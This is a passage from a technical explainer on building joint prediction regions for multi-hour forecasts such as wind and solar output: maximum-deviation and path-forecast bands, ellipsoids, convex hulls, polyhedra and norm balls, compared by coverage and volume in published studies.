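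Li and Chan (2011), in *Simultaneous Prediction Intervals*, applied the method to the future death rates of Americans and Canadians who were 60 years old in 2004. *Time-Simultaneous Prediction Bands* (Chan, 2011) reports 5,000 simulated paths. The 95% marginal intervals contained only 68% to 69% of the entire paths, so the joint band had to be considerably wider. If the 35 years had been independent, the intervals would have contained only 17%, so the simulated death rates of different years depend strongly on each other.

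### Searching for the narrowest box

Moving limits one at a time gives smaller boxes but requires choosing which limit to move. With ten scenarios, checking all 45 ways to leave out two confirms that 925 is the smallest possible area, but with 500 scenarios there are too many combinations to check.

Korpela, Puolamäki and Gionis (2014), in *Confidence bands for time series data*, studied the general problem of choosing which K of N curves to leave out so that the envelope of the rest (the smallest box that contains them) has the smallest total width over all times. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical amount of time. They instead used a greedy algorithm that repeatedly removes the curve whose removal narrows the envelope most, until K curves are gone.

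The greedy algorithm can miss the best answer, as it does with the ten scenarios. The envelope of all ten has a total width of 80 MW (42 in the first hour and 38 in the second). The algorithm first removes (30, 32), which saves 11 MW, more than any other single removal. The best second removal saves 7 MW and leaves a total of 62 MW. Removing (66, 70) and (72, 58) instead would have left 61 MW. Removing either of these alone saves little, because the other keeps the first hour's upper limit high.

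Korpela and colleagues constructed a case in which the greedy band can be arbitrarily many times wider than the best one, but they report that the algorithm performs well in practice. *Approximation Algorithms for Confidence Bands for Time Series* (Tatti, 2021) later presented approximation algorithms for the problem, which have a proven limit on how far their results fall short of the best answer.

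The box with the smallest total width does not always have the smallest area. The box with a total width of 61 MW has an area of 930 MW², while one with a total width of 62 MW has an area of 925 MW². Total width also adds the hourly widths in their original units, so hours with a large spread dominate it. If the dimensions are wind power and temperature, the sum has no meaning until the forecaster puts both on a common scale.

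### Maximum-deviation bands

For a maximum-deviation band, each scenario's nonconformity score is its largest standardised deviation from the hourly mean. In hour k the band runs from mₖ − cσₖ to mₖ + cσₖ, where mₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the scenarios in that hour and c is the 1−α quantile of these scores.

The dependence between the hours affects the band only through c. For 24 normally distributed hours and a 90% band, c is 1.64 if the hours are perfectly correlated and 2.85 if they are independent. The scenarios determine where c falls between these two values.

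In the ten-scenario example, the means for the two hours are 50.0 and 49.7 MW, and the standard deviations are 12.8 and 11.4 MW. When the scenarios are ranked from smallest to largest by their largest deviation, the eighth is (30, 32), at 1.57 standard deviations. The band therefore runs from 30 to 70 MW in the first hour and from 31.9 to 67.5 MW in the second. It leaves out (66, 70) and (72, 58), and its area is 1,426.

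Kolsrud's version, which Li and Chan call "Chebyshev bands", ranks the scenarios in the same way but then draws the envelope of those it keeps. Here the envelope spans 30 to 60 MW and 32 to 63 MW. Its area is only 930 because none of the eight scenarios comes near the band's upper limits.

| Box | First hour (MW) | Second hour (MW) | Scenarios inside | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal 80% intervals | 35–66 | 38–63 | 7 | 775 |
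| Adjusted intervals | 30–72 | 32–70 | 10 | 1,596 |
| One limit moved | 35–72 | 38–63 | 8 | 925 |
| Maximum-deviation band | 30–70 | 31.9–67.5 | 8 | 1,426 |
| Envelope of the eight scenarios closest to the mean | 30–60 | 32–63 | 8 | 930 |

Using only ten scenarios exaggerates these differences. In the mortality forecasts, the adjusted intervals and the Chebyshev bands differed in width by less than 5% on average.

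A symmetric band is wasteful for skewed distributions, however many scenarios there are. If output is usually near zero and occasionally high, the band extends as far below the mean as above it. Cutting it off at zero and at the farm's capacity reduces the volume without losing coverage, since no outcome can lie beyond those limits. The forecaster can also use separate spreads above and below the centre. An hour in which every scenario has the same value, such as solar output before sunrise, needs separate treatment because its standard deviation is zero.

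Dividing by σₖ is meant to give every hour about the same chance of a miss, a property that Wolf and Wunderli call balance. To show why balance matters, they construct a region with a marginal 90% interval for the first period and no limits for the others. This region contains the whole path 90% of the time but is useless after the first period.

*A Time-Simultaneous Prediction Box for a Multivariate Time Series* extends Kolsrud's band to a box over several variables and times together. It again ranks the simulated paths by a largest-deviation distance.

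### Allowing a few misses

Wolf and Wunderli build a band that allows up to k−1 misses by replacing the largest standardised deviation with the k-th largest. If this value is at most c, no more than k−1 periods lie outside the band.

For 24 independent, normally distributed hourly values at 90%, allowing two misses lowers c from 2.85 to 1.99 and makes the band 30% narrower. The narrower band contains all 24 values only 32% of the time. A chart of such a band has to show how many misses it allows, or readers will think it contains all 24 values 90% of the time.

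They also take account of uncertainty in the forecasting model itself, which scenarios from a single fitted model leave out. Their procedure is a bootstrap, meaning that it learns about forecast errors from artificial data:

1. Fit a model to the observed series and use it to simulate an artificial history and its continuation.
2. Fit the model again to the artificial history alone, and forecast the continuation.
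3. Divide each forecast error by its estimated standard error, and record the k-th largest absolute value.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and set c to the 1−α quantile of the recorded values.

Step 2 takes the most computing time, but Wolf and Wunderli warn against saving time by reusing the original model's parameters, because the artificial errors would generally be too small. They prove that the band's coverage approaches its nominal level as the observed series grows longer, if the distribution of the artificial standardised errors approaches that of the real ones.

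The method also gives one-sided bands. A user who needs only an upper limit can ignore errors on the other side in step 3. With independent normal errors and a 95% level, this lowers c from 2.86 to 2.63.

### Path-forecast bands

Jordà and colleagues build a band that looks similar on a chart but has a different purpose. They factor the covariance matrix of past forecast errors as Ω = QQᵀ, where Q has only zeros above its diagonal. The vector v = Q⁻¹u then splits a path of errors u into uncorrelated parts, each with variance 1. Each vₕ measures what is new in the error at step h, given the earlier errors.

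If the errors are normal, the sum of the squared parts over H steps stays below a known limit δ² with probability 1−α. Jordà and colleagues divide this limit equally among the steps, so that each part may be as large as δ/√H. Converted back to the original errors, the half-width of the band at step h is

(δ/√H) × Σⱼ |Qₕⱼ|

In their simulations they use a variant in which the limit for each part does not depend on the total length H.

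For two independent quantities at 95%, δ is 2.45 and the half-width is 1.73, which is narrower than the marginal interval's 1.96. The square contains both values only 84% of the time. Jordà and colleagues say they did not design the bands to guarantee joint coverage. They consider a box around the entire circle too conservative for most path forecasts, because it protects against the case in which one period takes all the deviation. They instead judge a path by its overall distance from the forecast, adjusted for correlation, and a path can meet this criterion even if one value leaves the band.

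Wolf and Wunderli regard the division by H as a mathematical error in an earlier paper by Jordà and Marcellino. The later paper gives a clear rationale for it, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about the band's purpose. Robust optimisation needs joint coverage, and the path-forecast band's joint coverage can be far below the nominal level. In simulations with all parameters known, Jordà and colleagues' 95% bands contained the whole 12-step path 81% of the time when the series had an autocorrelation of 0.5, and 94% of the time when it was 0.9.

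Coverage improves with persistence because the formula adds the absolute values of the parts of each forecast error. Two independent parts, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a combined standard deviation of 1.41, but the formula gives 2. In persistent series, the errors at later steps contain many such parts, so the band becomes very wide at those steps.

### How the bands perform

Wolf and Wunderli compared the methods on simulated series. For each setting they generated 1,000 series with 100 continuations each, for 100,000 tests of coverage. They also included Staszewska-Bystrova's "neighbouring paths" method, which discards the simulated paths with the largest ordinary distance from the forecast and draws an envelope around the rest.

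The table shows two of their settings, both with a history of 100 observations, 24 forecast steps and a nominal level of 90%. Each value in the persistent series depends on the previous two values, while each value in the short-memory series depends only on the current and previous random shocks. The width is the geometric mean of the 24 interval widths. In the last two rows, an outcome counts as covered if no more than the permitted number of values fell outside their intervals.

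| Method | Persistent: coverage | Persistent: width | Short-memory: coverage | Short-memory: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal intervals | 49.5% | 17.2 | 12.0% | 3.7 |
| Path-forecast band | 87.5% | 35.1 | 38.0% | 4.7 |
| Neighbouring paths | 95.0% | 35.5 | 81.5% | 6.3 |
| Maximum deviation | 89.6% | 26.1 | 87.5% | 6.4 |
| One miss allowed | 89.7% | 24.8 | 89.3% | 5.3 |
| Two misses allowed | 89.0% | 23.1 | 89.6% | 4.7 |

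The path-forecast band does poorly as a joint region in both settings. For the persistent series, it is a third wider than the maximum-deviation band but contains slightly fewer paths. For the short-memory series, it is narrower but misses most of the paths.

The neighbouring-paths method performs closer to the maximum-deviation band. In the settings where they report widths, Wolf and Wunderli found no noticeable difference in width between the two after allowing for coverage. However, the coverage of neighbouring paths is less dependable (95.0% and 81.5% in the table). Heavy-tailed or skewed errors made every method perform worse, but they affected the maximum-deviation band less than neighbouring paths.

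The forecasting model was wrong for the short-memory series because it assumed that each value depends on a few earlier values. The maximum-deviation band's coverage was still only 2.5 points below its nominal level, and it reached 89.1% with 400 observations. This is good evidence that the band tolerates mild model errors, though all the simulated series were stable over time, which real series often are not.

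The real-data tests are much smaller. Wolf and Wunderli forecast US economic growth over the next 12 quarters from rolling windows of 120 quarters. At a nominal 90%, the maximum-deviation band contained 89.7% of the 126 paths, the neighbouring-paths method 88.1%, the path-forecast band 73.0% and the marginal intervals 64.3%. The versions that allow one and two misses reached 85.7% and 87.3%. But successive paths share 11 of their 12 quarters, and the test period contains only 11 non-overlapping paths. That is enough to show that the marginal intervals cover too few paths, but not to distinguish 89.7% from 88.1%.

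Jordà and colleagues tested bands on the Greenbook forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's staff, whose forecasting model is not public. They estimated the covariance matrix from 40 past paths of errors at a time and evaluated 75 later paths, each covering the current quarter and the next four. The results for joint coverage were:

| Band | Inflation, 68% level | Inflation, 95% level | Growth, 68% level | Growth, 95% level |
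|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal intervals | 31% | 88% | 27% | 73% |
| Bonferroni | 79% | 92% | 72% | 100% |
| Path-forecast band | 60% | 93% | 51% | 91% |

The path-forecast band's coverage here was close to nominal at the 95% level but well below nominal at the 68% level. Testing only the 95% level would have made the band look like a joint region.

### Counting the same scenarios twice

A box fitted to scenarios usually holds a larger share of them than of new draws from the same model. For the envelope of all N scenarios, the size of this optimism follows from ranks. Jordà and colleagues quote a rule that the next value of a series lies between the r₁-th and r₂-th smallest of N earlier values with probability (r₂ − r₁)/(N + 1). The rule applies equally to scenarios drawn independently from one model. Between the smallest and the largest, the probability is (N − 1)/(N + 1), so a new draw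 falls outside in any one hour with probability 2/(N + 1). By the union bound, the probability that it falls outside in at least one of d hours is at most

2d / (N + 1)

For 11 hours and 500 scenarios, the bound is 22/501, or 4.4%. The true figure reaches the bound only if no path is the most extreme in more than one hour. When hours are strongly correlated, a single scenario often sets several limits, so the true figure is smaller. For 24 hours and 50 scenarios, the bound is 94%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

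By the same rule, the envelope of 19 scenarios is a 90% interval for a single hour, and the envelope of 199 is a 99% interval. Because the level depends on the number of scenarios drawn, a forecaster should not simply draw a band around all of them and label it afterwards. Lu (2025), in *A Novel Multiple Interval Prediction Method for Electricity Prices*, combines generated price scenarios into intervals and counts coverage one price at a time, so the coverage figures describe marginal intervals even though the scenarios are complete paths.

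In the ten-scenario example, we can estimate the optimism by leaving out each scenario in turn and drawing the envelope of the other nine. Three of the ten left-out scenarios fall outside: (30, 32), (66, 70) and (72, 58). This suggests that the box around all ten contains a new draw only about 70% of the time, so it is probably too small for an 80% box, even though it looked far too large.

Adjusted intervals have the same problem in a milder form. If a box's limits are the r-th lowest and r-th highest scenario values in every hour, a new draw falls outside it about as often as the scenarios themselves fall outside the next smaller box, whose limits are one rank further in. The algorithm stops at the first box that contains enough scenarios, so the next smaller box contains too few. The finished box therefore tends to contain new draws slightly less often than its nominal level. Kolsrud likewise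 warned that the estimated coverage of a band is likely to be below nominal.

Widening the box once more after the algorithm stops corrects this. The probability that a new draw from the model falls outside the box is then at most (αN + 1)/(N + 1), which is 5.2% for a 95% box and 500 scenarios. Even without a correction, the maximum-deviation band overstates its coverage less, because its limits depend on averages over all the scenarios instead of a few extreme values.

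Searching for the narrowest box makes the optimism much worse, because the search fits the box to chance gaps in the scenarios. Korpela and colleagues show this with 1,507 recorded heartbeats. They divided the heartbeats into groups, built bands from all but one group by removing some heartbeats and drawing the envelope of the rest, and measured the share of the remaining group that fell outside. To keep that share below 10%, they could remove only 27 heartbeats, rather than the 150 that a 90% band would suggest.

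Kolsrud estimates the true coverage by bootstrap and raises the target share of scenarios to compensate. Forecasters who can draw more scenarios can instead use one set to fix a sequence of boxes of increasing size and another to choose among them. If they take the smallest box that holds at least 476 of 500 new scenarios, another draw from the model will fall inside it with probability at least 476/501, or 95.0%. This avoids overstating coverage for any sequence of boxes, including one from a greedy search, but the probability applies only to draws from the model, not to the real outcome.

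### Two copulas and the same solar farm

Golestaneh and Gooi tested adjusted intervals against measured solar output and showed how much the choice of copula matters. They forecast output for one solar zone from 12 weather variables supplied by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. After fitting the marginal forecasts to data from April 2012 to May 2013, they joined the 11 daytime hours with either a Gaussian copula or a vine copula made of 55 pair copulas. They drew 500 scenarios per day from each copula and built boxes at all 19 nominal levels.

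| Measure | Gaussian copula | Vine copula |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | 397 | 617 |
| Akaike information criterion (lower is better) | −683 | −1,082 |
| Energy score | 0.0701 | 0.0700 |
| Variogram score | 0.916 | 0.914 |
| Average deviation from the nominal level | 6.3 points | 7.6 points |
| Average volume of the 95% boxes | 0.00489 | 0.00432 |

The vine fits the data far better than the Gaussian copula, even after the Akaike criterion penalises its extra parameters (the criterion's values imply 76 for the vine and 55 for the Gaussian). But the vine improved the energy score by only 0.2% and the variogram score by 0.3%, and the coverage of its boxes was further from the nominal levels.

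A copula that fits better does not necessarily produce better boxes, because every detail of the dependence between the hours affects the likelihood, while the size of an adjusted-intervals box depends only on how extreme each scenario's most extreme hour is. Both copulas also used the same marginal forecasts, so any errors in those forecasts affected both sets of boxes.

The Gaussian copula's boxes were too wide at low nominal levels and too narrow at high ones, while the vine's were mostly too narrow. Part of the narrowness may be optimism, because Golestaneh and Gooi counted the same 500 scenarios that set the limits. Optimism cannot explain boxes that are too wide, so the Gaussian dependence is probably at fault at low levels.

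The vine's 95% boxes had 12% less volume, or only about 1% less width in each hour. They also tended to contain the day's output less often than stated, so their smaller volume is weak evidence of greater sharpness. The 1.3-point difference in calibration is not decisive either, because a coverage figure near 50% from 245 days has a standard error of about 3 points. Golestaneh and Gooi did not say which method was better, because they had no established score that combined coverage and volume.

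Their charts also show that the boxes for levels below 50% are almost as wide as those for levels above it, which can surprise users. If 11 hours are independent, even a 5% box needs a 76% interval in each hour, because 0.76¹¹ is about 0.05. With normal errors, that interval extends 1.18 standard deviations on either side, compared with 1.87 for a 50% box and 2.83 for a 95% box. A marginal 5% interval for one hour extends only 0.06 standard deviations. Lowering the nominal level is therefore an inefficient way to narrow a box in many dimensions.

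## Using ellipsoids and polyhedra to follow correlation

If a wind farm's outputs at noon and 1 pm usually rise and fall together, the likely outcomes lie near a diagonal line. A box around them limits each hour separately, so two of its corners cover unlikely combinations, such as high output at noon followed by low output at 1 pm. An ellipse can tilt along the diagonal and leave those corners out.

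For two standard normal quantities with correlation ρ, the 90% ellipse has area 4.61π√(1−ρ²). The table compares it with the 90% box.

| Region | Area at correlation 0 | Area at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Box | 15.2 | 12.9 |

The box's area is at least 10.8 at any correlation, because each side must be at least as long as a marginal 90% interval, which has length 3.29.

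The same holds over a whole day. Suppose 24 normal hourly values have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring hours, falling to 0.9² for hours two apart, and so on. This correlation reduces the ellipsoid's volume, compared with independent hours, as much as cutting every hour's width by 55% would. Correlation can shrink the box's widths by at most 42%, and only if the hours are perfectly correlated.

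### Building an ellipsoid from scenarios

The ellipsoid's score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures deviations from the centre in standard deviations and allows for correlation. A deviation that goes against the usual pattern counts for more than one that follows it. The steps are:

1. Take the mean of the scenarios in each hour as the centre μ, or the median if a few extreme scenarios would distort the mean.
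2. Compute the scenarios' covariance matrix Σ. If scenarios are few, shrink it by multiplying every covariance between two different hours by 1−λ, with λ between 0 and 1, and leave the variances as they are.
3. For each scenario x, compute D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).
4. Set the threshold c to the 1−α quantile of these values.
5. The region is every outcome whose D² is at most c.

In the ten scenarios from the previous section, a wind farm's outputs in two successive hours have a correlation of 0.91. The scenario (30, 32) is 27 MW from the centre in ordinary distance, and its D² is 2.5. The scenario (72, 58) is closer, at 24 MW, but its D² is 7.2 because the first hour is far above its mean and the second is only a little above. The eighth smallest D² is 2.5, so an 80% ellipse has an area of about 475 MW², compared with 925 MW² for the smallest box that holds eight of the scenarios.

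As with boxes, the threshold should come from a different set of scenarios than the one used to shape the region. Past forecasts can help to choose the λ that gives the smallest ellipsoids once each has its required threshold.

In *SPACE*, Li, Koa and Huang (2026) build ellipsoids this way from the scenarios of eight forecasting models, with a median-based centre. When the covariance matrix is nearly singular, they invert it only in directions where the scenarios vary by more than a small tolerance. This keeps the computation stable, but the score then excludes deviations in the remaining directions, so the region, taken literally, is unbounded in them. Shrinkage avoids this problem.

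They also show that the error in the covariance matrix is roughly proportional to √(d/M), where M is the number of scenarios, so halving the error takes four times as many scenarios. They think M need not be large once it exceeds d. That seems optimistic when the threshold also comes from the scenarios, because 50 scenarios for 24 quantities give a badly distorted ellipsoid. It is more reasonable for their method, which sets the threshold from past outcomes, so a poorly estimated shape mainly makes the region larger.

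The shape can also come from past forecast errors, whose covariance is used by an earlier method, MultiDimSPCI. In Li and colleagues' tests on seven datasets, the coverage of their own scenario-based regions differed from the 90% target by 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 3.2 for MultiDimSPCI. But MultiDimSPCI's regions were typically smaller in the cases where its coverage was within five percentage points of the target. The two methods also choose their thresholds differently, so these results do not show that scenarios give a better shape than past errors.

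### When the chi-squared threshold fails

If the forecast distribution is normal and correct, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses this fact to define ellipsoids without simulation. The threshold on D² for a 90% ellipsoid is 4.61 for two quantities and 33.2 for 24.

The shortcut is risky in many dimensions, because normal theory leaves so little room for variation. With 24 quantities, it puts 90% of the D² values between 13.8 and 36.4. Suppose instead that errors are normal on any given day, but their variance is half the average on calm days and one and a half times the average on stormy days, with equally many of each. An ellipsoid built from the average covariance and the chi-squared threshold then behaves as follows:

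| Nominal level | Coverage on calm days | Coverage on stormy days | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | 0.3% | 37% |
| 95% | 100% | 55% | 78% |

The region is far too large at the low level and too small at the high one. An empirical threshold would correct the overall coverage, but coverage would still be higher on calm days than on stormy ones. To correct that, the covariance matrix has to change with conditions. A matrix computed from each day's scenarios already does this if their spread is right. Without scenarios, a model can predict the matrix from each case's inputs, as in *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (2025).

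In their 2017 study of ellipsoidal regions, Golestaneh and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They built the ellipsoids from point forecasts rather than scenarios. The centre is a separate point forecast for each hour, and Σ is the covariance of recent forecast errors. For electricity prices, where the covariance changes slowly, they used exponential smoothing, which gives older errors steadily less weight. For wind and solar power they used DCC-GARCH, a model from finance in which variances and correlations change over time.

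They then fitted a threshold for each of 19 nominal levels, from 5% to 95%, by minimising a score that combines coverage error with volume on the training data. They evaluated the regions on 532 days of prices and about eight months each of wind and solar power. The full-day regions had 24 dimensions for prices and wind and 11 for solar power. They also evaluated smaller regions, including some for pairs of neighbouring hours.

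With chi-squared thresholds, the ellipsoids were too wide at low nominal levels and too narrow at high ones, and their coverage differed from nominal by as much as 47 percentage points. With fitted thresholds, coverage was close to nominal on all three datasets. The largest fitted threshold in 24 dimensions was about 70, whereas the chi-squared value at 95% is 36.4. The fitted ellipsoid is therefore about 39% wider in every direction and has more than 2,000 times the volume.

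Golestaneh and colleagues conclude that the errors were not normal. As evidence, they drew artificial outcomes from normal distributions with the forecast centres and covariances, and the chi-squared ellipsoids covered these very well. But the covariance forecasts in that test were correct by construction, so errors in the covariance forecasts could also explain the failure on real data. A fitted threshold corrects average coverage in either case, so a forecaster can use one without knowing the cause.

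The study also shows that the older "uncertainty budget" was arbitrary. Users picked a threshold between 0 and d², where d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the ellipsoid at the maximum threshold of 4 contained 90% of the price outcomes and 82% of the wind and solar outcomes. In 24 dimensions, the maximum is 576, and the resulting ellipsoid is almost three times as wide in every direction as the largest fitted one.

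### Convex hulls of scenarios

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The convex hull of the scenarios is the smallest convex set that contains them all. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull follows correlation without needing a covariance matrix.

The hull of the ten wind scenarios contains all ten, but its area is only 357 MW², smaller than that of the 80% ellipse. Five of the ten scenarios are corners of the hull. If we leave out any one of these five, it falls outside the hull of the other nine, so the hull probably contains a new draw only about half the time.

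With more dimensions, nearly every scenario becomes a corner. Golestaneh, Pinson and Gooi (2018), in *Polyhedral Predictive Regions for Power System Applications*, measured how often hulls of wind scenarios contained the actual output:

| Hours forecast together | Coverage of the convex hull |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90.4% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 6 | 56% |
| 12 | 10% |
| 24 | almost 0% |

They advise against hulls in more than four dimensions. The standard algorithm for constructing one was also very slow above eight dimensions and failed to converge above nine. Checking whether an outcome lies inside a hull is much easier, because it doesn't require constructing the hull. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the scenarios, so a linear programme can search for weights that give the outcome.

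Drawing more scenarios does very little to help their convex hull contain the outcome. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) show in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that the number of points must grow exponentially with the dimension to keep the same chance that their hull contains a new point. In one test, they used random projection to shorten images of handwritten digits to a few numbers each and drew the hull of 50,000 training images. The hull contained 83% of new images with 10 numbers per image, 12% with 20 and none with 30.

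Another drawback is that a hull has no nominal level, so a user cannot ask for a 90% hull. Golestaneh and colleagues also tried trimming the hull by first discarding scenarios with an extreme Mahalanobis distance. In two dimensions, this made the hull much smaller and reduced coverage from 90% to 87%, but the cut-off was again a chi-squared value.

Even so, hulls have worked well in some planning problems. *Two-Stage Robust Unit Commitment for Co-Optimized Electricity Markets* (2018) uses the hull of past renewable generation profiles to decide which power stations to switch on. In its case studies, the method needed only a fairly small number of profiles to outperform a conventional robust model and a stochastic one. This is consistent with the coverage results, because a day can fall outside a 24-dimensional hull due to a small unusual feature that makes no difference to the plan, such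 as a dip at 3 am. The user then has to test the plan itself, because the hull's coverage gives no useful guarantee that the plan is safe.

A polyhedron is a region with flat faces, such as a box or a convex hull. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization Using Scenario-Induced Uncertainty Sets* (2021) describes polyhedra intended to still reflect dependence but be less conservative than the full convex hull and easier to compute with.

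### Polyhedra with a chosen level

The 2018 study also proposes two polyhedra that have a nominal level and need no scenarios. Like the path-forecast band, both start by converting the forecast error into uncorrelated parts with variance 1. If Λ is an upper triangular matrix with ΛᵀΛ = Σ⁻¹, these parts are

z = Λ(y − μ)

An ellipsoid limits the sum of the squares of the parts. The polyhedra limit other measures of their size:

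- P¹ is the set of outcomes with |z₁| + … + |z_d| ≤ Γ.
- P^∞ is the set of outcomes with max |zₖ| ≤ Δ.

In two dimensions, P¹ is a stretched diamond and P^∞ is a slanted box. For two normal quantities with a correlation of 0.9, each has an area of 6.6 at the 90% level, close to the ellipse's 6.3 and about half the area of the upright box.

The differences grow with dimension. For 24 normal quantities at the 90% level, P¹ has about 4 times the volume of the ellipsoid and P^∞ about 400 times, equivalent to being 6% and 28% wider in each dimension. P^∞ is so much larger because its corners include outcomes in which all 24 components are extreme at once.

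Unlike the ellipsoid, the polyhedra depend on how the error is split into parts. For example, reversing the order of the hours changes Λ and therefore the shapes of P¹ and P^∞.

To set Γ, Golestaneh and colleagues computed |z₁| + … + |z_d| for each of the last 60 days, ranked the sums, and took the one that gave the desired coverage, such as the 54th smallest for a 90% region. They set Δ in the same way, using the largest term in each day's sum, and updated both values every day. They used point forecasts as the centres and estimated the covariances with DCC-GARCH, as in the ellipsoid study.

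They tested the regions on one Australian wind farm, with 2 to 24 hours forecast together, and on midday output in three solar zones. Both polyhedra had fairly stable coverage at all levels and in all dimensions, and P¹ tended to be smaller than P^∞. The adjusted intervals from the previous section, built from 500 scenarios, were poorly calibrated. On one day with 12 hours forecast together, the 80% box had more than 100 times the volume of P¹, equivalent to being about 47% wider in each hour.

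This is good evidence that following the correlation makes the regions smaller, but weaker evidence that polyhedra are better calibrated than boxes. The size of the polyhedra was based on recent outcomes, while that of the boxes was based entirely on the scenarios. A box with a threshold from the same 60 days would probably have been much better calibrated. The volume comparison covers only ten days for each dimension.

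A simpler benchmark, often used in robust optimisation studies, did much worse. It builds a box from the point forecast plus or minus a fixed percentage. With 20% on either side, the boxes contained the output 25% of the time for 2 hours, 10% for 6 hours, 2% for 12 hours and never for 24 hours. One reason is that a box's width depends on the forecast instead of its likely error, so the box has almost no width when the forecast is close to zero.

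For six hours, the polyhedra and ellipsoids had similar coverage and volume, so the choice between them depends mostly on which shape the optimisation problem can handle.

### Why optimisers want convex shapes

A robust plan must satisfy its constraints for every outcome in the region, and a region contains infinitely many outcomes. Convex shapes make the worst case easy to find. If a constraint depends on a weighted sum aᵀy of the hourly values, the largest value of that sum over an ellipsoid is

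aᵀμ + √(c aᵀΣa)

A linear function over a polyhedron reaches its largest value at a corner, so a linear problem with a polyhedral region can be rewritten as another linear problem. With an ellipsoid, it becomes a second-order cone programme, which is nonlinear but still tractable. According to Golestaneh and colleagues, the advantage can reverse when the constraints are quadratic. A single ellipsoid then leads to a solvable semidefinite programme, while a polyhedron makes the problem NP-hard.

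A polyhedron with many corners or faces can still be practical to use in optimisation. In 24 dimensions, P^∞ has about 17 million corners but only 48 faces. P¹ has 48 corners and about 17 million faces, but an optimisation problem can represent it with few constraints by adding one variable for each |zₖ|.

A smaller region does not always give a cheaper plan. For two standard normal quantities with a correlation of 0.9, the 90% regions allow these deviations from the forecast:

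| Quantity that matters to the plan | Ellipse | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Change from one hour to the next | ±0.96 | ±3.60 |
| Total over both hours | ±4.18 | ±3.60 |

The ellipse is much better for an operator who worries about sudden changes in output. The box is better for total energy, although it has twice the area, because the ellipse is longest in the direction where both hours are high or low together. The ellipse also gives wider limits for single hours. For 24 independent normal values, a 90% ellipsoid reaches 5.76 standard deviations from the centre in each hour, compared with 2.85 for a box. Before choosing a shape, it is worth computing the worst case for the quantity the decision depends on.

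### Physical limits and skewed forecasts

Like a symmetric band, an ellipsoid can extend below zero output or above full capacity. If the forecast is close to zero, almost half of the ellipsoid may be impossible outcomes. Golestaneh and colleagues recommend adding the physical limits to the optimisation as extra constraints. This loses no coverage, and the remaining region is still convex, but it no longer has a simple volume formula, so its size has to be estimated by random sampling.

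An ellipsoid still fits a skewed forecast poorly after its impossible part is cut off, because an ellipsoid large enough to include the occasional high values also includes many unlikely combinations. One remedy is to draw the ellipsoid around the normal values z that the Gaussian copula uses and convert the region back to megawatts. The converted region stays within the limits and follows the skewed marginals, but it may not be convex.

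Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, learn the shape from data instead. Their regions are norm balls, sets of the form

‖M(y − μ)‖ₚ ≤ 1, where ‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |v_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The matrix M stretches and tilts the region, and p controls how rounded it is. The region is a diamond like P¹ when p is 1 and an ellipsoid when p is 2, and it approaches a box, possibly tilted, as p becomes very large. When p is below 1, the sides curve inwards and the region is not convex, so p must be at least 1 if a user needs a convex set.

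The method searches for the M, μ and p that give the smallest-volume region containing a share 1−α of the points. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even when p is fixed. Braun and colleagues use gradient descent, which may stop at a region that is not the smallest. In forecasting, the points could be today's scenarios. For 24 hours, M alone has 300 free parameters, so a region fitted to a few hundred scenarios would also fit their chance features, and its threshold would have to be set using new scenarios.

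For regression problems, they let M vary with the inputs, train it together with the point predictor, and reset the threshold on separate data. They tested this on nine datasets with 2 to 16 outputs, at nominal levels of 90% and 99%. The norm balls had the smallest average volume in 16 of the 18 comparisons, with coverage close to nominal. The table gives three of the results at 90%, with each volume converted to a width per dimension by taking its d-th root.

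| Dataset (number of outputs) | Box | Ellipsoid, one covariance | Norm ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (2) | 3.48 | 3.42 | 3.18 |
| scm1d (16) | 2.71 | 1.74 | 1.47 |
| scm20d (16) | 3.45 | 2.64 | 1.51 |

The choice of p is only one possible reason for the improvement. The ellipsoid in the table has the same shape for every case, while the norm ball adapts to the inputs and has a retrained centre. Braun and colleagues also transformed the outputs to a standard distribution first, which removes much of the skewness that a flexible shape is meant to handle.

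Their results also show that an ellipsoid is not always narrower than a box. At the 99% level on the taxi data, the ellipsoid's width per dimension was 6.19 and the box's was 5.33. The box's limits adapted to the inputs, and with only two outputs this apparently mattered more than following the correlation.

A single norm ball is still symmetric about its centre, so Braun and colleagues also allow a different p and different scales in each part of the space, which gives asymmetric regions. This version often overfitted in regression when M depended on the inputs.

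### Forecasts with several peaks

An ellipsoid fits worst when the likely outcomes form separate clusters. If a weather front will arrive either before noon or after 3 pm, the scenarios may form two clusters, with the centre of the ellipsoid between them, where outcomes are unlikely.

*Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with vehicle positions at an intersection. The prediction errors form a single compact group at 0.2 seconds ahead but three clusters at 3 seconds. With half of the calibration data used for the shape and half for the threshold, a single ellipsoid had an average area of 6.82 at 3 seconds, compared with 2.79 for a union of three smaller ellipses. Both met the 95% coverage target in all 500 runs.

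The union was less dependable when there was only one group. At 0.2 seconds, a few of the 500 runs produced extremely large regions, which raised the average area to 628. Lützow and colleagues optimised another version jointly on all the calibration data. It avoided these extremely large regions and had an average area of 42.7, but it took up to a minute to compute and has no formal coverage guarantee.

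An optimiser can handle a union of separate ellipses, which is not convex, by requiring the plan to be safe for each ellipse. But if the constraints are linear in the uncertain quantities, the worst case over the union is the same as over its convex hull, so removing the empty space between the clusters does not improve the plan. The smaller region is still useful for showing which outcomes are likely, for example when a driver-assistance system must predict where another car will be.

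## Letting the scenarios determine the shape

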